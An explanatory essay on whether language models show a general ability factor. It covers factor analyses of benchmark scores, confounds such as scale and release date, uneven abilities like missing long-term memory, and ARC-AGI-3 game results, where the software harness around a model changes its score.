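Language models have now taken enough of the same tests for researchers to repeat Spearman's analysis with models in place of pupils. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the results of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between human mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. The final version appeared in 2024, so the models are now old.

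The tests given to the models were unusually reliable, which partly explains the high correlations. The median test had 300 questions, far more than most people could answer without tiring. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a good test battery for people does, and none measured spatial ability.

Later analyses used newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance in scores on ten benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to compare models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the figure was 90 percent.

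| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the leading factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 percent |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75 percent |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90 percent |

Some analyses find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI found that the largest component of benchmark scores was general capability. The next largest distinguished models that were good at carrying out long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's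 Claude models fitted this description best.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that the common factor is weakening as companies build models that specialise in reasoning. The factor explained 92 percent of the variance in four tests among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among models released from September 2024 onwards. However, the earlier group had only eight models and the later one had four. By the later period, the best models were also close to full marks on some of the tests, and a narrow range of scores lowers correlations even without specialisation. When the paper combines models from all periods, the factor still explains more than 90 percent of the variance in the same four tests.

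### Ability, achievement and scale

Ilić and Gignac doubted that their factor measured artificial intelligence, which they define as a system's capacity to complete novel tasks. A model may do well on a test because it has learned from similar questions, just as a pupil who has memorised past papers may get top marks in every subject without being good at solving new problems. Ilić and Gignac therefore called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it mainly reflects achievement.

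The factor could also arise because companies usually give newer models more training of every kind. Similarly, if children aged six to sixteen all took the same tests, the older ones would do better on nearly everything, so the scores would correlate strongly even if the subjects had nothing in common. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* makes a similar adjustment by subtracting from each model's score the value that a straight-line trend predicts for its release date. The common factor then explains 77 percent of the variance instead of 90, so the trend over time accounts for some of the factor but not most of it.

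Models released on the same day still differ in size and in how much text they were trained on. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) correlated 0.54 with the general factor, which accounts for 29 percent of the variance. Companies also train their models on much the same internet text, and many try to improve their results on the same well-known tests.

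Suppose a model's score in each subject is the sum of a shared part, which depends on the overall scale of its training and is the same for all subjects, and a part specific to that subject. If the shared part has three times the variance of the specific part, scores in any two subjects will correlate across models at 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. Yet each model might have learned law entirely from legal texts and chemistry entirely from chemistry texts, with neither helping the other.

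This doesn't rule out a common mechanism. Ilić and Gignac suggest that models may differ in how efficiently they process information of every kind, and a better learning method could help with both law and chemistry. But as with Thomson's model of human abilities, the correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Uneven profiles

A strong common factor doesn't mean that models have the same balance of abilities as people. The invented scores below show why.

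| | Reading | Mathematics | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 2 |
| Model C | 90 | 80 | 3 |
| Educated adult | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Across the three models, every pair of tests correlates perfectly, and one factor explains all the variance. But even the best model has almost no long-term memory, and the factor can't reveal a weakness that all the models share.

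Dan Hendrycks and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They tested for ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human abilities, and gave each 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, a deficit closest to severe amnesia in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 percent and still be unable to store new long-term memories.

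In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to any such total. They regard intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in many environments, and they think nobody can list and weight all the possible goals without making arbitrary choices. Suppose one system scores 90 in language and 40 in vision, and another scores 60 and 65. The first leads by 65 to 62.5 if the two skills count equally, but the second leads by 63 to 60 if vision counts for 60 percent.

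They call AI "strange intelligence" because it can combine superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make. So neither a single absurd error nor a high IQ test score proves whether a system has broad ability. A person's IQ score is useful because it correlates with much else the person can do, but these correlations may not hold in a machine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel overreach when they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with a century of evidence that scores on different mental tests correlate positively (the positive manifold). Their objection is also weaker when one system is ahead at almost every skill. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a brother who is better at one skill with a sister who is better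 at two thousand. Only a very odd weighting of the skills would rank the brother higher overall. Ranking language models by a single number therefore loses little information, since their scores rise together, but comparing a model with a person that way can lose a great deal.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games

To find out whether a model can do more than reproduce what it has learned, researchers need tasks it hasn't seen. In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by François Chollet, released a test of this kind called ARC-AGI-3. It consists of simple computer games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the games.

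The foundation keeps some of the games off the public internet and uses them for official scores. It reported the first score below in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the next in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and the last two in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

| Result | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, as revised | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 percent |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 percent |
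| September 2026, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 percent |
| September 2026, provider's harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9 percent |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize uses its standard harness to compare models from different companies. For the higher score, GPT-6 Astra also had OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information about earlier moves still available to the model. The two results came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference reflects the software around the model rather than progress over time.

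These results weaken the suspicion that language models only reproduce what they have practised. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of most of the unfamiliar games even with the standard harness. OpenAI may have trained it on the published games or similar ones, in which case part of the gain would be near transfer, but a person who has played many computer games has the same advantage.

The difference between the harnesses also supports the view that these systems have uneven abilities. GPT-6 Astra apparently reasons well enough to solve nearly all the games but needs help keeping track of what it has already tried, much as a person with a poor memory needs a notebook. An employer would judge the model and harness together.

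Learning a short game is still far from learning a profession. A trainee surgeon builds skill over years, remembers last month's mistakes and has to satisfy examiners who have seen many other trainees. ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. A score on one kind of puzzle, however high, can't show whether the same capacity would work for law, surgery and accountancy.

### Why people are a poor guide to machines

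People's abilities correlate, perhaps partly because of shared genes, health and schooling, and all people have brains of much the same design. None of this applies to language models, whose scores depend on their designs, training text and what their makers chose to improve. A company can add a lot of programming practice to a model's training and very little of anything else.

The groupings of mental abilities found in people have not fit language models well. Ilić and Gignac expected the 12 tests to form four groups, as the theory of human abilities predicts, but a statistical model with those groups gave impossible results. They had classed HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, as a reasoning test. It correlated only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, which involved numbers, but 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading.

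*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also looks for groups of abilities by removing the common factor and examining the remaining correlations. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24, which the paper interprets as a sign of specialisation. But arithmetic alone would produce about the same figure. When five tests contribute almost equally to the common factor, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. A positive remainder on one test must therefore be offset by negative remainders on others, and the expected average correlation is −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25.

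The two clearly positive correlations were between competition mathematics and advanced science questions, and between primary-school arithmetic and programming. In people, we would expect the two kinds of mathematics to correlate with each other. With only 19 models, this is a hint at most, but it is another reason not to assume that machine abilities group together as human ones do.

Researchers could test for a single general capacity more directly in machines than in people. They could train the same model twice, leaving out all legal texts the second time, and see what it did worse besides law. They could also give two identical copies long training in different professions and measure how fast each learned a third. If improving one part of the model made it learn everything faster, it would have something close to a single general capacity. If each improvement helped with only a few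 subjects, its makers would have to build up its range piece by piece, even if the finished system could do every job.
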